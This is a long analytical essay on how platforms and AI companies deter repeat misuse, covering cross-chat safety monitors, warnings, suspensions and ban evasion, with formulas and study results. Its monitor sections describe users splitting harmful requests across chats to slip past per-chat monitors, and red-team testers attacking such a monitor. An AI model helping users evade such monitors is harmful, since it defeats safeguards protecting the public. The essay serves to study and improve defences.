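A flag that carries over between a user's chats would spare most people these restrictions, because it would affect only those whose earlier chats raised concern. OpenAI introduced such a system for ChatGPT in 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier chats. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. It may then try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest safer alternatives.

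In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the updates improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 52 percent in cases of possible harm to others and by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the updated model responds safely. A 52 percent improvement could take the rate from 20 to about 30 percent, or from 60 to about 91 percent.

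The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score matters more for innocent users, because a mistaken note can affect their later chats. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries, but a few people with bad notes would hardly change an average over everyday chats. The effect of a mistake is mild, since the user gets a more cautious answer and keeps the account. The system covers only self-harm and harm to others so far, and OpenAI may extend it to biology and cybersecurity.

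Isak and Dressman measured how many more attacks a monitor catches when it considers all of a user's chats together. Their 336 test scenarios included simulated users who collected the parts of a phishing kit or a petrol bomb in separate chats, along with ordinary conversations and failed attempts. A monitor that judged each chat alone caught 44.6 percent of the attacks. Their system, Magnet, caught 75 percent. It compares the assistant's answers with an expert's list of the components an attack needs, and raises a flag when the user has obtained enough of them. Its record of those components is permanent, so harmless chats in between don't dilute it.

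Judging by its published scores, about 95 percent of Magnet's flags were correct on a test set balanced between harmful and harmless cases. If half the cases were harmless, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6 percent of them. At the same error rates, on a service where one user in a thousand is assembling something dangerous, it would flag nearly 50 innocent users for every guilty user it caught. The real ratio may be lower, because some of the harmless test cases were failed attacks, which look unusually suspicious. A company could reasonably use such flags to choose which accounts a person should review, but not to ban accounts automatically.

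Magnet also relies on each user keeping to one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) instead links chats by their content. Its monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether to refuse the latest request.

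The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks in harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87 percent of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75 percent at a similar error rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8 percent and the ordinary one 55 percent. Each wrongly refused something in 1.47 percent of harmless conversations, or 14,700 per million. The extra checks added negligible delay for about 99 percent of traffic.

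Six testers who fully understood how the monitor worked then attacked successive versions of it for two months, with 1,159 user IDs between them. They tended to reuse variants of the same attempt, even after changing IDs, and the monitor flagged their requests more often as related attempts built up across chats. A longer history within a single chat helped the monitor only at first.

This kind of monitoring changes the arithmetic of repeated attempts, because each failure can now expose the user. If a failed attempt leads to detection with probability $d$, and detection puts an end to the attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is

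$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

With $p$ at 2 percent and $d$ at 10 percent, the chance of success is about 17 percent however many chats the user opens, whereas without detection the user would eventually succeed. The 10 percent figure is illustrative, not measured, and it would be lower for a user who works hard to disguise the attempts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such a user can still hide evidence from their monitor and complete part of a task.

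## Warnings and suspensions: how many sanctioned users offend again

A company that catches a user breaking its rules across several chats can warn them or suspend them temporarily. Both sanctions usually leave the user on the same account, so the company can see what they do next.

### Counts of repeat offenders

Game companies have published several reoffending figures. Microsoft's games network gives players strikes, which Xbox (2023) compared to points on a driving licence. A player with two strikes is suspended for a day, one with four is suspended for a week, and one with eight loses messaging, multiplayer games and other social features for a year. Each strike expires after six months. Xbox (2024) reported how many players then received another penalty.

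Activision, which publishes the shooting game Call of Duty, mutes players who abuse others in voice or text chat. Gamecytus' *Read the Call of Duty Voice Chat Moderation Q&A* (2023) reproduces an early repeat-offence figure from the company, and Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) gives a very different one. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 Wikipedia editors after their first temporary block. Half of all Wikipedia blocks last a day or less.

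| Who received the sanction | Kind of evidence | Sanctioned again | Time allowed for a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox players suspended in 2022 | Company count | 33% | Up to a year |
| Xbox players given a strike from August 2023 | Company count | 12% | Nine months at most |
| Xbox players given a strike after a voice report | Company count | 2% | Not stated |
| Call of Duty players given a first warning, 2023 | Company count | 80% | Not stated |
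| Call of Duty players penalised for voice chat, 2024 | Company count | 20% | Not stated |
| Wikipedia editors after a first block | Researchers' analysis of public logs | 15.4% | One week |
| The same editors | Same | 38.5% | Six months |
| The same editors | Same | 52.3% | Whole record |

Activision's 2023 and 2024 figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish the complete turnaround they appear to show. The 2023 figure covers players who had received only a warning, while the 2024 figure covers players who had received a penalty such as a mute. A muted player can't reoffend by voice until the mute ends.

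The measured rate of reoffending depends heavily on when the counting stops. Half of the Wikipedia editors who reoffended did so within 32 days, but others did so only after years. Xbox's 12 percent includes players who received their strike shortly before the company calculated the figure, so it can't be compared with the 33 percent for 2022. The Wikipedia sample is also a fairly promising group, because the researchers left out accounts that existed only to cause disruption and required at least a month of activity and eight comments before the block.

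The recorded rate of repeat offending is lower on Reddit than on Wikipedia. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million removals affecting 9.3 million Reddit users between 2021 and 2025. At least three quarters of the users had no further removal on record. The study could only count removals where a moderator left a comment naming the user, so it probably missed many repeats.

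Every count of this kind depends on detection. Suppose that 60 percent of warned users break the rules three more times each, and that the company detects each violation with probability $q$, independently of the others. The share of users it records as reoffending is

$$0.6\,[1-(1-q)^3]$$

If $q$ is 10 percent, the company records a reoffending rate of 16 percent and can announce that 84 percent of warned users never reoffended. If it then improves its detection to 50 percent, the recorded rate rises to 53 percent, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Companies also count people as reformed if they quit or carry on under another name, as the banned Wikipedia editors in the study by Niverthi and colleagues did.

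Activision's claims of progress have the same problems. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) reports that repeat offence rates had fallen by 43 percent in Black Ops 6 and 38 percent in another game since December 2024, during which time the company sent millions of warnings. It doesn't give the starting rates. Black Ops 6 had come out only in October 2024, so the comparison starts when the game was new and exciting and ends when many of those players had probably stopped playing.

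### Regression to the mean

Even a perfect count of repeat offences wouldn't show what a sanction achieved, because companies tend to sanction users when they are behaving worse than usual. Their behaviour would probably move back towards normal even without a sanction, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose that users average $\mu$ violations a week and that the correlation between one week and the next is $\rho$. If the spread stays the same from week to week and the relationship is linear, people who committed $x$ violations this week will on average commit

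$$\mu + \rho(x-\mu)$$

next week. With an average of 1 and a correlation of 0.4, users who committed five violations this week would commit 2.6 next week. This is a fall of 48 percent without any sanction. Casual offenders should show the effect most strongly.

To separate the sanction from the calming down, researchers need a comparison group of people who behaved just as badly and were not sanctioned.

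### A natural experiment at Facebook

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West found such a group at Facebook. One of the three worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company. Their study is a natural experiment, in which similar people receive different treatments because of circumstances rather than the researchers' choice.

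A Facebook classifier scores comments from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from most readers. Above a higher one, it deletes the comment and warns the person who wrote it. People whose comments score just above the deletion threshold are much like those whose comments score just below it, so a sudden difference in how the two groups behave afterwards is likely to come from the deletion and the warning.

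The threshold isn't perfectly strict, because users can report a low-scoring comment and other systems can spare a high-scoring one. The researchers allowed for this by dividing one jump by another:

$$\text{effect of deletion} = \frac{\text{jump in later violations at the threshold}}{\text{jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold}}$$

For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.06 per user, a deletion would reduce later violations by 0.12 per affected user.

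The data covered 412 million public comments by American adults in the summer of 2022. First-time offenders just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Deletion with a warning reduced this by 0.12, or about half.

Part of the reduction came from warned users commenting less. They wrote 4.6 fewer comments that week than users just below the threshold, who averaged 13. Commenting therefore fell by about a third and violations by about a half, so a smaller share of their comments must have broken the rules. Over four weeks, the researchers could no longer detect a drop in commenting, but warned users still had 0.19 fewer violations each, compared with 0.20 fewer over three weeks. They apparently didn't offset the early reduction by breaking the rules more later, though the benefit may have stopped growing by the end of the month.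 This is uncertain because the samples for the longer periods were smaller.

People with a recent violation also got a 24-hour suspension. The researchers left that day out of the follow-up, since nobody can break the rules while suspended. Violations fell by 0.11 per user in the first week and by 0.28 over four weeks, although the true four-week figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.48. These effects are similar to those for first-time offenders. The study can't separate the effect of the suspension from the effects of the deletion and warning that came with it.

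Hiding comments made no detectable difference to what their authors did next.

This study is probably the best evidence that sanctions change behaviour on the same account, but it applies only to borderline comments, since the method works only near the threshold. Someone who posts explicit threats may react differently. The study also counted a violation only when Facebook acted on it, so a user who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have stopped.

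Research on explanations has the same difficulty. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used 32 million Reddit posts to examine how explaining removals to users related to their later posts and removals. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations reduce later violations. Zhou and colleagues think it is unclear whether people who keep posting after an explanation have accepted the rules or found ways around them. The Reddit study was observational, and moderators may have explained removals more often to users who seemed likely to listen.

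### An experiment with warnings on Twitter

Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment, reported in *Short of Suspension*. In July 2020 they identified 5,754 recently created Twitter accounts that had used hateful language, and waited for Twitter to suspend some of them. They then looked for followers of the suspended accounts who regularly used such language themselves, and found 4,327 suitable people.

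The researchers randomly assigned each follower to a control group or to one of six warnings. Each warning was a public tweet that told the follower that Twitter had suspended an account they followed and that hateful language could get them suspended too. Two warnings stressed the consequences of a suspension, two stressed the credibility of the threat, and two stressed the legitimacy of the sender. Each pair had a stronger and a weaker version.

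Before the experiment, about 7 percent of participants' tweets contained hateful language. A warning reduced this share by 0.7 percentage points, or a tenth, over the next week. Since the average participant tweeted eight times a day, this is roughly 0.4 fewer hateful tweets per person per week. The researchers found no effect over a month.

The researchers sent the tweets from accounts they had created, with about 100 followers each, so nobody had much reason to fear the sender. Yildirim and colleagues expect that an official warning could do more, but acknowledge that it might provoke a backlash, which their tweets did not. If only a minority of users react that way, an average may not show it. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* that after Reddit closed many communities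 at once, the users who stayed were 4.1 percent less toxic overall, but a small group had become markedly worse.

Facebook's deletions had a larger and longer effect than these warnings. This may be because the deletions came from the platform itself and took something away from users, but the two studies measured different behaviour on different sites.

### Accounts that Twitter restored

Much less is known about people who come back after a longer suspension. *I'll be back* (Kapoor, Jain and colleagues, 2021) began with 56,927 accounts that had tweeted about India's 2019 general election and were under suspension on 29 June that year. By 8 October, 1,626 were active again. Among the 688 that had tweeted in both halves of 2019, tweets per day fell by 54 percent from the first half to the second, while a comparison group of ordinary accounts tweeted slightly more. The emotional tone of the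 tweets hardly changed.

The 54 percent figure is not a good measure of deterrence. The researchers didn't know when Twitter had restored each account, so they used 29 June as the dividing line. All of these accounts were still suspended then, so some of the inactivity afterwards was due to the suspension itself. The total number of tweets fell by much less between the two halves of the year, about 35 percent.

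Regression to the mean is another likely cause. Before June, the restored accounts had tweeted about three times as often as the comparison accounts, so their activity had more room to drop. Twitter may also have suspended some of them by mistake or after someone hacked them, in which case the owners had no misbehavior to correct.

The study can't provide a reoffending rate either, because it measured emotion and sentiment rather than rule-breaking. If its main result holds at all, suspended users were quieter when they returned but otherwise changed little.

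### Certainty, severity and fairness

Research on crime generally finds that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, a conclusion closely associated with the criminologist Daniel Nagin.

The evidence from online services fits this, but none of it is strong. On Wikipedia, editors blocked for more than a day were as likely to reoffend as those with shorter blocks, but more likely to leave. Within a month, 30 percent of them had left, compared with 24 percent of those with shorter blocks. Xbox shortened 44 percent of the suspensions that would previously have lasted three days or more, and still reported that most players didn't reoffend. In the Twitter experiment, messages about what users would lose if suspended seemed least effective, but the differences between messages were small.

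For AI companies there is a further reason to doubt severity. Suppose that a user gains $b$ from a violation, that the company detects it with probability $q$, and that the penalty costs the user $c$. A user who weighs this up will go ahead if $b$ is greater than $qc$. In this simple model, doubling the penalty works just as well as doubling detection. But a user who is willing to open a new account never has to bear a penalty larger than the replacement cost, $R$. They will therefore go ahead if

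$$b > q \times \min(c, R)$$

If replacing an account costs a user who evades bans $20, a permanent ban is no worse for that user than a $20 fine. If the company detects 2 percent of violations, the expected cost of each violation is 40 cents, and making the ban harsher won't change that. Detecting half of violations would raise the expected cost to $10.

Low detection rates also make graduated sanctions very slow. If a company warns, then suspends, then bans a user, and each step requires a new detection, the user commits $3/q$ violations on average before losing the account, where $q$ is the detection rate. This is 150 violations when $q$ is 2 percent and 15 when it is 20 percent.

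Detection rates are hard to find. Activision wrote in an earlier *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (January 2024) that players had reported only one in five of the offences its automated voice moderation found. AI companies can't rely on reports from other users when a user is alone with the model. Yildirim and colleagues tracked 5,754 Twitter accounts, and only 59 lost access within two weeks, though not all of the accounts had necessarily broken a rule.

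The odds of suspension also depend on the offence. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that posting a scam or adult content predicted a Twitter suspension more strongly than posting hate speech did. Users have little reason to take a warning seriously if the company rarely enforces the rule they broke.

The model's refusal is the one sanction AI companies have that is both quick and fairly certain. If certainty matters most, a refusal with a warning that the company may act on further attempts could deter more people than a rare ban weeks later. No company seems to have tested this publicly.

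A company can catch more offenders by lowering the threshold at which it acts, but this produces more false positives, which are unfair and may undermine deterrence. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found that editors who apologised were less likely to reoffend, and that those who challenged the block were somewhat more likely to. When a moderator shortened a block, the editor was much less likely to reoffend, although the typical reduction was only 22 hours. Feeling fairly treated may have made the difference, or moderators may have been good at recognising people who were sorry.

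Mistaken sanctions are common enough to matter. According to Pure Xbox's *Xbox Reveals Safety Data For 2025* (2026), 26 percent of 332,000 appeals against Xbox penalties succeeded in 2025, so Microsoft reversed around 86,000 decisions. At Anthropic, 11 percent of appeals succeeded in the first half of 2026. Users choose whether to appeal, so neither figure is an error rate for all sanctions.

The sender and wording of a warning may matter too. Zhou and colleagues found that users were most likely to comply after removals by bots, meaning that they neither cut back sharply on posting nor kept breaking the rules. Users were most likely to cut back after messages from a shared moderator account. For serious violations, long explanations were associated with worse outcomes, and emphatic appeals to the good of the community with better ones. These are correlations, and only 33 of the 480 combinations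 of wording and circumstance tested remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, the results give AI companies no reason to think that an automated warning must be less effective than a human one.

### Warning steps at AI companies

OpenAI presents a warning as an opportunity to review and adjust one's use. Reasons for a warning include trying to get round safety filters, running automated spam or phishing, sharing API keys without permission, and unusual patterns of use. The next step is a temporary suspension, which OpenAI announces in an email with a link for appeals. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* reported in November 2026 that even people who ask for child sexual abuse material may first receive a warning, with suspension and permanent removal as further steps.

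Anthropic's approach is similar but less fully specified. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article that compares the company's help pages, notes that Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break the rules. On one page, Anthropic promises a warning before suspension, but that page covers a narrower topic, and the article reports no general guarantee. Companies that use Claude through the API get a warning when violations across their whole account pass a threshold, so one persistent offender among thousands of customers could easily fail to trigger it.

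Anthropic says a person banned from Claude can still log in to export their data. This is fair to people with years of work in their chats, especially those banned by mistake, but it also makes a banned account easier to replace.

Google's terms for its generative AI services, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let the company suspend or end a user's access for breaking its policies, and specifically mention severe or repeated violations.

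None of the three companies appears to publish a reoffending rate, or even the number of warnings it sends. Anthropic (2025) reports 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2025. These figures show how often the company used its harshest sanction, but not how many people had stopped after a milder one. The companies have the data to calculate the reoffending rate. If they send warnings when a classifier's score passes a threshold, they could also use the Facebook method, which doesn't require leaving obvious offenders unsanctioned as a control group.

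### From public posts to private chats

Nearly all of this evidence comes from places where other people are watching, but the Facebook result may not depend on other users seeing the sanction. Facebook sent its warnings privately, and other users saw no sign that a deleted comment had existed. People changed their behaviour without public embarrassment, which suggests that a private warning from an AI company could also work. The Twitter warnings are less informative here because they were public. Yildirim and colleagues couldn't send private ones because Twitter let users block messages from strangers.

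Other benefits of moderation need an audience. When Facebook deleted a comment in a thread with 20 comments or fewer, other people committed about 0.9 fewer violations later in the thread, on average. One deletion could apparently stop a quarrel from spreading. A warning in a private chat can affect only the person who receives it.

The motive for breaking the rules may matter more than the audience. Someone who threatens a stranger in a comment thread is often angry and has lost interest by the next day. A person who insults Claude after a bad day at work is in a similar position, so the Facebook result is a reasonable guide to what a warning would do. Someone who asks a model for working malware will still want it after a warning. They may learn mainly that the company noticed, and disguise the next request better.

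AI assistant users can also leave more easily than Facebook users, who would lose contact with friends. A fall in violations on warned accounts would therefore be weaker evidence at an AI company than at Facebook that users are behaving better.

Unlike a warning about a public post, a warning about a private chat also shows the user that the company checks conversations they may have thought nobody would read. This could frighten some people into stopping and drive others to a service that keeps no records. No published study seems to have measured how many stop and how many switch.

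## New accounts after a ban: who returns, how fast, and how they are recognised

After banning somebody, a company has to recognise any new account that person opens. Niverthi and colleagues studied this problem on Wikipedia, using its records of people whom moderators had caught running more than one account.

### Building the pairs

Wikipedia calls an account a sockpuppet if the person who controls it also controls at least one other. Moderators look for sockpuppets using software and manual checks. By March 2021 they had recorded 19,395 groups of accounts, each apparently controlled by one person. Researchers merged the groups that had accounts in common, which left 18,707.

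Some sockpuppets break the rules without evading a ban, such as when someone runs two accounts at once to win an argument. To find ban evaders, the researchers put each group's accounts in chronological order and looked for a ban followed by a new registration. They paired a banned account with a later one only if the new account was the first that the person opened after the ban, and the ban was the last before the new account appeared.

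Suppose moderators ban account A on 1 March and account B on 3 March, and the same person opens C on 5 March and D on 8 March. The rule, which gives each child account exactly one parent, pairs B with C. It doesn't pair A with C, because B's ban was closer to C's creation, or B with D, because C was created before D.

It produced 32,661 pairs. The researchers analysed only the earliest pair in each group, 8,551 in all, so that a few persistent people would not dominate the results. Groups with any pairs averaged nearly four, so many of these people came back more than once.

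### Who came back

The researchers compared the parent accounts with 55,027 banned accounts that had no known successor. They matched accounts banned within a week of each other, so changes in how strictly Wikipedia enforced its rules shouldn't explain the differences between the two groups.

| Median | Banned, no known successor | Parent account | Child account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time active | 4 hours | 18 days | 3 days 12 hours |
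| Edits | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Different pages edited | 1 | 7 | Not given |
| Time between edits | 3 minutes | 7 hours | Not given |

Users who later evaded a ban were less conspicuous from the start than those who did not. Three people checked samples of 100 usernames from each group against Wikipedia's rules on names. They found one or two inappropriate names among the evaders' original accounts and seven to nine among the others.

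Some of the contrast may come from how moderators recognise returning users. An account with 15 edits on seven pages gives them plenty to compare with a later account, while one with three edits gives them almost nothing. A vandal who kept returning but used each account for only a few minutes could easily end up in the group with no known successor. The study is therefore good evidence that patient, committed editors return, but weaker evidence that impulsive ones don't.

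### How long they stayed away

Half of the child accounts appeared within 4 days and 20 hours of the parent's ban. The gaps had a standard deviation of 255 days, so some people waited many months. The typical child account lasted three and a half days before moderators banned it too.

Take an imaginary evader who always stays for 3.5 days and then disappears for 4.8. The share of time this person is present is

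$$\frac{3.5}{3.5+4.8}\approx 42\%$$

Repeated bans would then have removed the person from Wikipedia more than half of the time, without ever ending the problem.

On typical figures, the bans reduced the evader's edits by only about 14 percent, compared with 58 percent for their presence. A typical parent account made 15 edits in 18 days, or 0.83 a day. A typical child made six in 3.5 days, or 1.7 a day, a faster pace that the researchers suggest may reflect a stronger wish to get a message across. Over the whole 8.3-day cycle, the child's six edits come to 0.72 a day, compared with the parent's 0.83.

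Neither result is an estimate for real evaders, because the long-run share of time someone is present depends on the average stay and the average absence, not the medians. Suppose one person's absences last 1, 5 and 300 days. The median absence is 5 days, but the average is 102. With stays of 3.5 days, the person is present about 3 percent of the time, not the 41 percent the median would suggest. The medians may also describe different people, since those who return fastest may be the easiest to catch. An absence only means that moderators found no account, so some of these people may have been editing throughout under names nobody connected with them.

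### What changed in the new account

Child accounts resembled their parents in most of the ways the researchers measured. The researchers calculated the overlap in edited pages by dividing the number of pages both accounts had edited by the number either had edited. The average was 0.12 for real pairs and 0.0001 for parents matched with unrelated banned accounts. Real pairs also shared more words in their edits and in the comments explaining them. Their usernames were only slightly more alike than those of unrelated accounts.

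In 2,718 of the 8,551 pairs, or 31.8 percent, the child account lasted longer than the parent. Niverthi and colleagues call these successful evasions. If parent and child lifetimes had followed the same distribution, about half of the children would have outlasted their parents. The lower figure suggests that moderators usually caught the same person faster the second time. Some children will have outlasted their parents only because the parent happened to be banned early, perhaps within an hour, so a successful evasion doesn't show that the person had learned to hide.

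On average, though, the child accounts that lasted longer swore slightly less than their parents had, while those that moderators caught sooner swore slightly more. The longer-lived accounts also had usernames less like the old ones and a more impersonal, reasoned writing style. Yet they returned to their parents' pages more than the others did, with an average overlap of 0.136 compared with 0.115.

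### The evaders nobody caught

The data leave out evaders who escaped notice and people who came back and behaved themselves, so the study can't show what share of banned users return. The researchers also assembled the evader and comparison groups in different ways, so the 8,551 evaders' 13 percent share of the combined total is not a return rate. The comparison group was what remained of 1.35 million records of banned accounts after the researchers had filtered out known sockpuppets and some other kinds of block, and it probably includes unidentified evaders.

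Many evaders may go undetected. Niverthi and colleagues cite official Reddit figures from 2020 showing that moderators identified only 10 percent of evaders. The true share may be even lower, since Reddit can't count evaders whom neither its moderators nor its own systems have noticed.

If a ban is judged by harmful use per person, it has succeeded when someone who loses an account opens another and never breaks the rules again. Reddit's rules page *Disrupting Communities* seems to leave room for such people after a ban from the whole site, because it describes evasion in that case as using other accounts "to violate Reddit policies". After a ban from a single community, using another account to get round the ban is enough to count as evasion. A company that removes all returning users as soon as it recognises them will also remove those who would have followed the rules, and will never learn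 how many there were.

### Three ways to spot an evader

The researchers also built classifiers to help moderators. They used logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features of an account and turns the total into a probability. They left out usernames, which are easy to change, and didn't use IP addresses or other personal details.

They measured most of the results by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of evaders caught against the share of innocent accounts flagged as the threshold changes. It has a simpler meaning:

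$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{a random evader scores higher than a random other account})$$

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | When the classifier runs | Alternatives it must rule out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a return | At the parent's ban | Other banned accounts | AUC 0.78 |
| Detect a return early | After three edits by the new account | Ordinary new accounts | AUC 0.85 |
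| Detect a return at the ban | When the new account is already under suspicion | Other malicious accounts | AUC 0.90 |
| Match child to parent | Once the evader is identified | Up to 50 recently banned accounts | MRR 0.97 |

Prediction relied mainly on how much and how widely an account had edited, which alone gave an AUC of 0.72. Writing style alone gave 0.56, and dates and times were no better than guessing. These results may be imprecise because the published size of the test set, 2,555 accounts with one evader for every 120 others, implies only about 21 evaders. The paper also describes setting aside a fifth of all parent accounts for testing, or about 1,700, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

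Early detection would be more useful to moderators, because three edits is about half of what a typical child account makes before its ban. But the test made the job easier than it would be in practice. The classifier saw each new account next to one banned account and judged whether the two belonged together. For a real newcomer, nobody knows which banned account to use, so the software has to try them all. If each comparison wrongly finds a match with probability $f$, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent newcomer matches at least one of $N$ banned accounts is

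$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If a check wrongly matches a newcomer to a given banned account one time in a thousand, and each newcomer is compared with 1,000 banned accounts, 63 percent of innocent newcomers would match at least one. That figure assumes the comparisons are independent, which real ones aren't, but the risk still grows with every ban.

The matching result uses a different measure, the mean reciprocal rank. For each known child account, the classifier ranks the candidate parents from most to least likely. If the true parent of child $i$ comes in position $r_i$, then over $n$ children

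$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A parent ranked first contributes 1, one ranked second a half, and one ranked tenth a tenth. A score of 0.97 could mean that the true parent came first for 94 percent of the children and second for the rest. Random ordering of 50 candidates would score only about 0.09. The true parent was in the top five 99 percent of the time.

The task was also the easiest of the four, because the classifier was given an account already known to belong to an evader and a short list that included its parent account. An AI company wouldn't have such a short list, given the millions of bans reported in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*.

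### Why most flags would be wrong

An AUC of 0.85 may sound good enough to act on. Whether it is depends on how rare evaders are among new accounts. Let $\pi$ be the share of new accounts that belong to evaders, $t$ the share of evaders whom the classifier flags, and $f$ the share of innocent accounts it flags. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose that one new account in 1,000 belongs to an evader, and that the classifier flags 77 percent of evaders and 20 percent of everyone else. The two percentages are invented, but a classifier with an AUC of around 0.85 could produce similar ones. Among a million new accounts, it would flag 770 of the 1,000 evaders and 199,800 of the 999,000 innocent users, so only about 0.4 percent of its flags would be correct.

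A stricter threshold makes a larger share of flags correct but misses more evaders. If the classifier flagged only 1 percent of innocent users, it might catch 20 percent of evaders. That would mean 200 correct flags and 9,990 false positives, so about 2 percent of flags would be correct and four in five evaders would go undetected.

The same tool works far better on accounts that have already attracted suspicion. If one in ten of those belongs to an evader, 30 percent of flags are correct at the original threshold. That is too few to justify automatic bans, but it would give reviewers a sensible place to start. Niverthi and colleagues similarly say moderators shouldn't penalise anyone purely on suspicion of evasion, and warn that overly strict automation can put newcomers off.

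### Reddit and Twitch

Reddit enforces its rule against ban evasion on a large scale. The figures below come from Reddit's *Q3 2024 Safety & Security Report* (2025) and the two quarterly reports before it. They cover sanctions by Reddit's own staff and systems, not by its volunteer moderators.

| Quarter | Reports of ban evasion | Account sanctions for ban evasion |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | 13,402 | 301,139 |
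| January to March 2024 | 15,215 | 367,959 |
| April to June 2024 | 15,167 | 273,511 |
| July to September 2024 | 14,555 | 186,739 |

Over the year, Reddit imposed about 1.13 million of these sanctions and received about 58,000 reports. Even if every report had led to one sanction, reports would account for only 5 percent of the total, so Reddit must have found most of the accounts another way, presumably through automated detection. Users and moderators seem to notice only a small part of the evasion that Reddit acts on.

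Sanctions fell by almost half between the first and third quarters of 2024, while reports hardly changed. Fewer people may have been evading bans, or Reddit may have been catching fewer of them. Changes in enforcement have affected its numbers before. Hypebeast's *Reddit Says It's Banning More Users Who Post Harmful Content* reported a 200 percent rise in permanent suspensions in 2022, which Reddit attributed partly to wider enforcement against ban evasion and harassment.

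More recent numbers are harder to find. The highlights in Reddit's announcement of its transparency report for the second half of 2025 covered spam, harassment and legal requests but not ban evasion. Reddit has since clarified that users may not create accounts in bulk with scripts or AI agents.

Reddit also gives volunteer moderators filters that hold suspicious posts for review. One targets likely spammers, and each community can set its sensitivity. A high-confidence setting holds fewer posts than a low-confidence one. The communities affected by the filter's errors can therefore choose between missing more offenders and getting more false positives.

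In 2021, the live video site Twitch launched Suspicious User Detection, a tool that labels accounts as likely or possible ban evaders. Twitch said in its announcement, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, that banned people often create new accounts, "jump back into Chat, and continue their abusive behaviour". The tool applies machine learning to account signals that Twitch didn't name in the announcement.

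Twitch doesn't automatically ban likely or possible evaders. According to Silicon Republic, messages from a likely evader reach only the streamer and the moderators, who can leave the restriction in place, watch the user or ban them. A possible evader can chat normally, but the moderators see a flag. The tool is on by default, and streamers can switch it off or add accounts by hand. Twitch chose this design because it expected both false positives and missed evaders.

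This arrangement is sensible because many flags are likely to be wrong. A wrongly flagged viewer keeps their account, though others can't see their messages for a while, and a person who knows the channel makes the final decision. However, Twitch gave no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how often moderators overrule the tool.

### When returning costs an audience

A banned Wikipedia editor can do much the same things from a new account as from the old one, but a banned Twitter user who returns has to win back followers. Research on supporters of Islamic State, the jihadist group that controlled parts of Iraq and Syria at the time, shows how having to rebuild a following can affect people who keep coming back.

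*The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* (Berger and Perez, 2016) tracked a list of mostly English-speaking accounts between June and October 2015. An Islamic State supporter maintained the list to help others find each other. It usually held more than 1,000 accounts by late summer, though some didn't support the group. Over four weeks, an average of 1.8 percent of the list disappeared each day, nearly always because of suspensions. At that rate, half the accounts would have gone within about 38 days if all had run the same risk. The true rate was higher, because the researchers checked the list once a day and missed some accounts that Twitter suspended between checks.

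Some supporters argued that suspensions were futile because people would open new accounts. Berger and Perez tested this by following the four people who had returned most often. All four lost followers and became less active over the period, though some recovered better than others. Two later stayed online for several days in a row but didn't come close to their earlier numbers. Running several accounts at once didn't seem to protect anybody. Suspension also usually removed all of a user's old tweets.

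The supporters had plenty of replacement accounts. They took over abandoned ones and created others in bulk to give away, and one supporter claimed to have more than 52,000. But they couldn't easily replace their audience. The person who kept the list told others to worry less about how easily they could return and more about how efficiently they could rebuild their following.

The sample was only four people, and the researchers chose them because Twitter had suspended them so often. The researchers recognised returning users by their display names and profiles, so they would have missed anyone who came back in disguise. The supporters also mostly followed each other, so when Twitter suspended one, the others lost a follower. Part of each person's decline in followers may therefore have come from bans on their friends.

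By 2017, accounts that supported Islamic State were under much greater pressure from suspensions. *Disrupting Daesh* (Conway, Khawaja and colleagues, 2018) identified 722 such accounts that were active between February and early April that year. About 65 percent were suspended within 70 days of opening, and more than a quarter within five days. The median account had 14 followers, compared with 177 for similar accounts in 2014.

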